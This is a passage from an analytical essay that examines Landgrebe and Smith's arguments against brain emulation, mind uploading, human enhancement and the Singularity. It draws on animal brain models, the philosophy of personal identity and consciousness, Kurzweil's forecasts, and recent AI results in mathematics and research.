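Other tests are ones that psychologists give to people. In one, the subject watches a series of letters and responds whenever a letter matches the one shown a set number of places earlier. Linssen and Koene would add questions about private memories and tests of professional skill. The copy should match the original's results, not improve on them, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic.

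This is at least a start on the missing list of requirements, and no item on it requires a forecast of what the original would do next. But Linssen and Koene say that nobody has agreed on which tests to include or what scores would be good enough, and that passing even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. They also expect uploading to change someone's personality and goals, so they suggest testing the copy straight away. Their proposal is not evidence against B2, because they assume that whole brain emulation is feasible.

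A system could also pass tests of behaviour alone for the wrong reasons. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write and argue just like the diarist, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A true emulation would recall the event or report that the memory was missing. The report therefore keeps the 2008 roadmap's requirement that an emulation reproduce the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs.

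### What models of animal brains can do

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field as of September 2025. They count a model as covering a "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They rated existing models on ten scales, and none scored highly on all ten. The table gives the main results for four animals; the neuron counts for the fly and the mouse are common estimates.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
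|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete for several worms | About half | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Activity that controls the eyes; swimming in response to moving scenery |
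| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million | Parts of the cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |

The worm is the best test, because it is small and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The most advanced model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 kinds of ion channel. The neurons control a simulated body with 96 muscles and receive feedback from its surroundings.

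Its builders checked the simulated cells against electrical measurements of five real neurons, and filled in the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They also had no measurements of the connection strengths, so they adjusted these until the neurons' activity rose and fell together in roughly the pattern that imaging shows in real worms. The model then crawled towards an attractive chemical in a zigzag, as real worms do. When the builders removed the connections between neurons, it moved forward less well.

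This is more than the worm modellers had in 2023, when the Astral Codex Ten reviewer wrote that nobody could model the animal's behaviour. But it is only one behaviour of an animal that also sleeps, searches for food and learns which smells to avoid. The model's 136 neurons also fall well short of the 90% standard for a whole brain. Because the builders tuned the connections to fit the recordings, the match with those recordings is weaker evidence than if they had measured the connections first.

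A different group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' next activity. The best predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate that extending this to 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. These networks predict the activity without copying the mechanism that produces it. BAAIWorm copies part of the mechanism, and its builders judge it by whether it moves like a worm, not by whether it predicts what a particular worm will do. BAAIWorm is too incomplete to refute B1, but what it lacks is not the ability to predict, and it is the only one of the two that could be developed into an emulation.

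It mostly lacks data, which bears on B2. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's cells. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are signalling molecules, and no model includes any of them. In one large experiment, biologists stimulated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that biologists would not predict from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Even the wiring diagrams of two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

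Landgrebe and Smith can fairly cite all this as evidence that models of living systems are very hard to obtain, but it does not show that they are impossible to obtain, because each gap is a specific missing measurement that someone could try to make. In 2023 a group of scientists proposed to work out what every neuron in the worm does by systematically stimulating the neurons and recording the effects. If modellers had all that data and still could not produce a simulated worm that behaved normally, B2 would look much stronger. If they did produce one, B2 would be false as a general claim, since Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms as complex systems.

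The results for larger animals are less informative. The fly models show that a complete wiring diagram can be used to predict how some circuits respond, but these are partial models of the kind that Landgrebe and Smith accept. Engineers have also run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but with simplified neurons and without the wiring of any actual person. Those runs test the hardware and are no evidence against B2, which is about whether anyone can obtain the right model to run.

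The practical case against emulation is strongest for mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers will be able to map the structure of ever larger brains, but they expect recordings of single cells to cover only a small part of them for the foreseeable future. In the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses, about a cubic millimetre, people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells. Even a perfect map would leave out much of what determines how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each cell fires. Recordings often cannot fill the gap, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity.

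They plan to learn in worms, flies and fish how to infer what a cell does from its structure and molecules, and then to apply the same rules to mammals. They describe this inference as an unsolved problem. Anyone who wants to emulate a particular human brain will need to solve it, because the detailed scan takes place after death, when there is no activity left to record.

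## Uploading a person, enhancing the body and Kurzweil's forecasts

Even if neuroscientists learned to infer what each cell does from its structure, and could therefore emulate a human brain, that alone would not give many transhumanists what they hope for. Simon's defence of machine intelligence requires only some mind of the human kind, but someone who signs up for uploading wants to wake up as the upload. For that, the person must survive the copying, and the copy must be conscious.

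### A brain copied at noon

Suppose a hospital scans Anna's brain at noon without harming it and starts an emulation in a simulated copy of the same room. At noon, Anna and the emulation have the same memories, temperament and worries about a job offer in another city. But the emulation is not exact down to the last ion, and small differences can grow. By evening, Anna has accepted the job and the emulation has turned it down.

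A model of Anna might be expected to do what she does, but its disagreement with her about the job does not show that it isn't a continuation of her. Suppose a machine had instead duplicated her atom by atom, so that two living women walked out of the hospital. They would hear different noises and talk to different people, and by evening they too might disagree about the job. Nobody would say that the one who refused it had stopped being a continuation of Anna by refusing. Any two continuations of one person would drift apart in this way.

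Some differences would count against the copy. Suppose Anna would accept the job in about 70 of a hundred repetitions of the afternoon. If a hundred runs of the emulation also produced about 70 acceptances, a single refusal would be something Anna herself might have done. If they produced only five, the emulation would have changed something about her, perhaps her appetite for risk. Nobody can rerun Anna's afternoon, so testers would have to compare many decisions over months to tell a changed character from chance.

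As Landgrebe and Smith say, an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory, but Anna was only ever going to have one. The publisher's description of the second edition of their book also attacks a more ambitious hope, that AI could "solve physics" and create a perfect simulation of reality in which people would enjoy digital immortality. Anna's copy would not need a perfect simulation of reality either. It would need surroundings good enough to live in, and people already spend whole evenings in video games with very crude physics.

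By evening there are two Annas, which raises another difficulty. They cannot both be the person who came in at noon, because they are not the same person as each other. Philosophers call this kind of sameness numerical identity and distinguish it from likeness. A woman of fifty is numerically identical to the child she once was, although the two are not much alike, so survival does not require close likeness. The two Annas suggest that close likeness is not enough for survival either.

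The difficulty remains even if the scan kills the patient. *Your Digital Afterlives* discusses scanners that destroy a body while mapping it down to its molecules, after which a computer runs an exact replica. The replica would then be the only candidate for being Anna, but it would have been made in the same way as if she had survived. The book says that minds are "copied; but they are not moved". It also holds that people will be their future bodies without being identical to them, so it does not treat identity as the only thing that could matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that people have reason to care about the continuity of their memories and character, whether or not it amounts to identity, and someone who agrees with him may be content with the copy.

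The answer also depends on what a person is. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, examines several accounts of what an uploaded person would be, including an immaterial soul, a computer or part of one, and a pattern. If Anna is a pattern, it seems she could continue in a computer, but if she is an organism, it is hard to see how she could become a piece of hardware.

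*Do digital immortals dream of offline afterlives?* (2025) also concludes that nobody could live on indefinitely as an upload, but for a different reason. Its reason is that the mind of an exact replica would be directed entirely towards things that happened offline, from the birth of a child to what the original ate for breakfast one day in 1987. This is true of Anna's copy at noon, but by evening the copy would also remember its own afternoon, and after twenty years most of what it thought about might have happened since the scan.

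In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon leaves open whether a person could survive uploading. He allows that biological and digital minds may differ so deeply that philosophers should reconsider the question, but adds that nobody has yet shown that survival is impossible. That seems right, and the theory of complex systems will not settle the question, because it concerns what people can predict rather than personal identity.

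### Consciousness and the will

An unconscious copy would be no use to Anna, however many tests it passed. Landgrebe and Smith think every machine is unconscious, and one of their reasons, taken from the philosopher John Searle, has nothing to do with how hard brains are to model. They give the example of a dollar bill, which would still be a piece of paper if there were no people, but would no longer be money. Similarly, the electrical processes in a computer would continue without observers, but would no longer have meaning. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) conclude that nobody can realistically ascribe consciousness to what happens inside a machine, because consciousness does not depend on observers, whereas the mental features people see in a machine do.

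The usual reply comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. They can agree that a voltage represents the number seven only if an observer reads it that way, but one voltage can cause another without an observer. If the right pattern of causes makes a brain conscious, a machine with that pattern would be conscious even with nobody watching. People also attribute consciousness to one another, and that does not make it any less real.

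Searle's followers argue that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, so a simulated brain need not feel anything. Functionalists point out that a simulated calculation really is a calculation. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain, which a simulation only represents, or more like arithmetic, which a simulation actually performs. No experiment so far has settled this.

Landgrebe and Smith are in an awkward position here because they are materialists. They believe that conscious processes obey the laws of physics, so something physical about a brain must make it conscious. But Smith told Dormehl that nobody knows what is responsible for consciousness, and if that is true, it is hard to see how anyone could know that computers must lack it. In the same interview, Dormehl asked whether understanding the brain in enough detail would let people replicate one artificially and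 so produce intelligence or sentience. Landgrebe said that if people perfectly understood how each molecule worked, "we could probably replicate it" on a computer, but he objected that nobody can write the equations. On that view, the obstacle is the missing model rather than the nature of computing.

In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, a chapter written against the neuroscientist Sam Harris, Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an AI system will never develop a will, because nobody can model the will mathematically. Nor, they say, could a will evolve inside machines, since nobody can recreate the conditions under which it evolved in our ancestors. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) contains an early version of the argument. It quotes Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to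 order it to do. Landgrebe and Smith take this to mean that a machine will have no intentions until somebody can describe intentions mathematically.

This may be a fair point against a programmer who wants to write a will from scratch, but someone emulating a brain would model its neurons instead. Hurricanes form in weather models even though the only equations in them are for air, water and heat. If Anna's will comes from the activity of her neurons, a good enough model of the neurons would reproduce it without anyone having described it. B2 was already about whether anyone can build such a model, so the claim about the will adds no separate obstacle.

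### Changing a brain that already works

Not every transhumanist wants to leave the body. In an essay that Landgrebe and Smith cite, *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, Nick Bostrom describes a posthuman as someone whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacities far exceed what people can now reach without new technology. Such a person might still have a biological body. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers raising intelligence over several generations by selecting embryos.

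Landgrebe and Smith also reject surgical enhancement of the brain as a way to exceed human intelligence, and they deny that anyone could engineer a new, non-mechanical kind of complex system with its own intelligence. In their published replies to critics, they likewise deny that superintelligence could be created out of human beings. They rule out fusing people with machines because they think a seamless interface between mental processes and a computer is mathematically impossible to design. Their general reason is that engineers can build something to meet a set of requirements only if they have a model that predicts what it will do.

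That reason is much weaker here than it is against emulation. A living neuron, unlike a simulated one, works whether or not anyone understands it. A doctor who wants to improve a brain needs to know only what a particular change tends to do. As the reviewer on Astral Codex Ten wrote, "we build stuff we don't understand all the time!" Surgeons have used ether and later anesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Neurologists treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes deep in the brain, although they do not fully know why the treatment helps.

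A useful interface also does not have to be seamless. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about twenty electrodes, while a healthy ear has about 3,500 inner hair cells. At first many patients hear only buzzing or robotic voices. Over the following months their brains learn to make sense of the signal, a process the engineers did not have to model, and many patients can eventually use a telephone.

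Breeding needs even less theory. Farmers greatly increased the milk yield of cows by keeping the calves of the best animals, long before anyone could read a genome. Selecting human embryos for intelligence would be slow, since a human generation takes about 25 years, and many people would think it wrong, but neither objection is mathematical.

Landgrebe and Smith have a better case against the more extreme hopes. Doctors learn what a drug does by trying it on many patients, which they can do only when the changes are small enough that the patients are likely to survive them. In their chapter on Harris, Landgrebe and Smith also point out that the biochemical events in a brain differ between individuals, so an average over many patients may be a poor guide to any one of them. Someone trying to multiply a person's intelligence by a thousand would have no earlier patients to learn from and no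 model to use instead. This is a good reason to expect progress in small steps, with failures along the way, but it does not show that progress must stop at the present human limit.

Landgrebe and Smith also mistakenly take the scallop theorem, which the physicist Edward Purcell set out in 1977, to rule out all swimming in highly viscous fluids. They return to the theorem in their discussion of transhumanism, probably to argue against the hope for tiny robots that swim through the body.

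Purcell's theorem depends on the Reynolds number, which is the fluid's density times the swimmer's speed and length, divided by the viscosity. For a person in a pool it is around two million. For a bacterium 0.002 mm long, swimming in water at 0.03 mm per second, it is about 0.00006. At that scale momentum hardly matters, and Purcell calculated that a bacterium that stopped swimming would coast for less than the width of an atom. The distance a swimmer covers then depends only on the sequence of shapes it goes through, not on how fast it changes them. A scallop has one hinge, so it can only open and close, and at that scale each closing would undo the progress of the opening.

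A swimmer that cycles through its shapes without retracing them does move forward. Purcell described one with two hinges, and the rotating tail of a bacterium works on the same principle. Since 2009 engineers have built corkscrews about the size of bacteria and steered them through liquid with rotating magnetic fields. The scallop theorem therefore does not rule out Kurzweil's robots, but they would also need power and some way past the immune system, and nobody has come close to building one that could link a brain to the cloud.

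### The case against Kurzweil

Landgrebe and Smith think that people who expect AGI make two big mistakes: projecting the last century's pace of innovation into the future, and ignoring the limits that thermodynamics places on what anyone can model. Landgrebe and Smith also reject the idea that the brain is a kind of computer. Kurzweil is an obvious target for all these criticisms. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he told *Rolling Stone* that a person is "a software program, a very profound one", and that people die with their hardware because they have no backup.

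The charge about extrapolation is fair in principle. Landgrebe and Smith quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that the start of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one. But Kurzweil's extrapolations about AI have done better than his critics expected. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls that his 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 alarmed Stanford, which called a conference of experts to assess it. He says that their average estimate was a hundred years, that a fifth of them thought it would never happen, and that later polls have moved towards his date.

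However, Kurzweil's record of predicting AI is not much evidence about uploading, because the trends behind his forecasts are mostly in computing power. Uploading depends at least as much on how many living neurons researchers can measure.

Smith and Landgrebe's objection to treating the brain as a computer matters less than they suppose. Computers model the atmosphere, though nobody thinks it is a computer, and emulation likewise requires only that computers can model the brain. Kurzweil needs the stronger claim that a person is literally a program, because then running the program on new hardware would preserve the person and Anna would have nothing to worry about. He gives little reason to believe that a person is a program.

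No law of physics forbids a computer model of a system that takes in energy and gives off heat, and engineers simulate such systems, including flames and jet engines. When Landgrebe and Smith appeal to thermodynamics, they mean that systems of this kind are too irregular to model well enough, which is the same claim as B2.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered the objection that brains are too complex by arguing that the brain's design must fit into the human genome. The genome has about three billion pairs of letters, or roughly 800 million bytes. He estimated that removing the repetition would leave between 30 and 100 million bytes, which is less than many computer programs. The brain has far more connections than the genome could list, so he concluded that it must grow from fairly simple rules, with some randomness, and that scientists can hope to discover these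 rules.

The argument does show that the plan for growing a brain is finite and not very long. But the plan works only inside a living cell, which does much that the genome does not specify. The genome of *E. coli* would take up only about one million bytes, yet Landgrebe told Dormehl that scientists still do not understand how even the most primitive bacterium works. He overstated the point, since in 2012 biologists published a computer model that covered every known gene of a very simple bacterium. Still, that bacterium has only 525 genes, and modeling it took them years and thousands of measured values from the literature.

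A more serious problem for uploading is that Anna's genome contains none of her memories. An identical twin has almost the same genome but is a different person. Kurzweil's answer at best supports the hope of emulating a typical human brain, and an upload would still need a scan of the particular person's brain. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil is certain his father, who died of a heart attack at 57, will be back soon. Nobody scanned his father's brain, so any replica would have to be built from records and other people's memories. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about unrepresentative data is strong against that project.

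### Whether the Singularity needs an emulated brain

Landgrebe and Smith have a separate argument that the Singularity will never come. Slightly shortened, it runs:

- D1. A Singularity would require an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself.
- D2. At least in the early stages, the AI would need help from people, and would have to persuade them to pursue a series of very complex goals.
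- D3. Only an AGI could achieve such goals.
- D4. Therefore the Singularity would require an AGI.
- E. AGI is impossible, so the Singularity is impossible.

D2 is doubtful, because AI companies are already trying to build more intelligent machines and need no persuading. The larger weakness is in the last step, where Landgrebe and Smith derive the impossibility of AGI from the impossibility of brain emulation. This step depends on a premise they call A2, that the only way to engineer intelligence comparable to a human's is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. A2 needs a good argument, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

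Recent results make it harder to defend. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of short logical conditions can be satisfied by setting each variable to "true" or "false". According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other results relied, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a refutation by the AI company OpenAI came with a computer-checked proof. Its competitor Anthropic (October 2026) published another refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of that method with no human input.

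In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith dismiss high scores on AI tests partly because the answers may have leaked into the training data. Good evidence supports this concern for some tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, as well as signs that models had seen some of the solutions. But leaked answers could not explain a model's success on a problem that nobody had solved before.

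Smith and Landgrebe could reply that mathematics, like the game of Go, is a closed world with fixed rules, and that an AGI would have to cope with the open one. Research is less closed than mathematics or Go. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose and interpreted experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate program ran them. The model used its experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. Choosing good experiments is only part of what an AI would need to do to meet D1. Nor does the result make the model an AGI in Smith and Landgrebe's sense, since choosing experiments is a long way from looking after children in a playground, one of their examples. But it shows that a machine can do some of the most demanding intellectual work without being a copy of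 a brain. If A2 is false, the impossibility of brain emulation no longer implies that AGI or the Singularity is impossible.

The same results do not affect the claim about brain emulation. Claude does not model anyone's neurons, and a faster method for 3-SAT provides none of the measurements that a brain emulation would need. AI may well help neuroscientists trace cells through their images and look for rules that connect structure with function, but they would still need recordings from living cells to check those rules.
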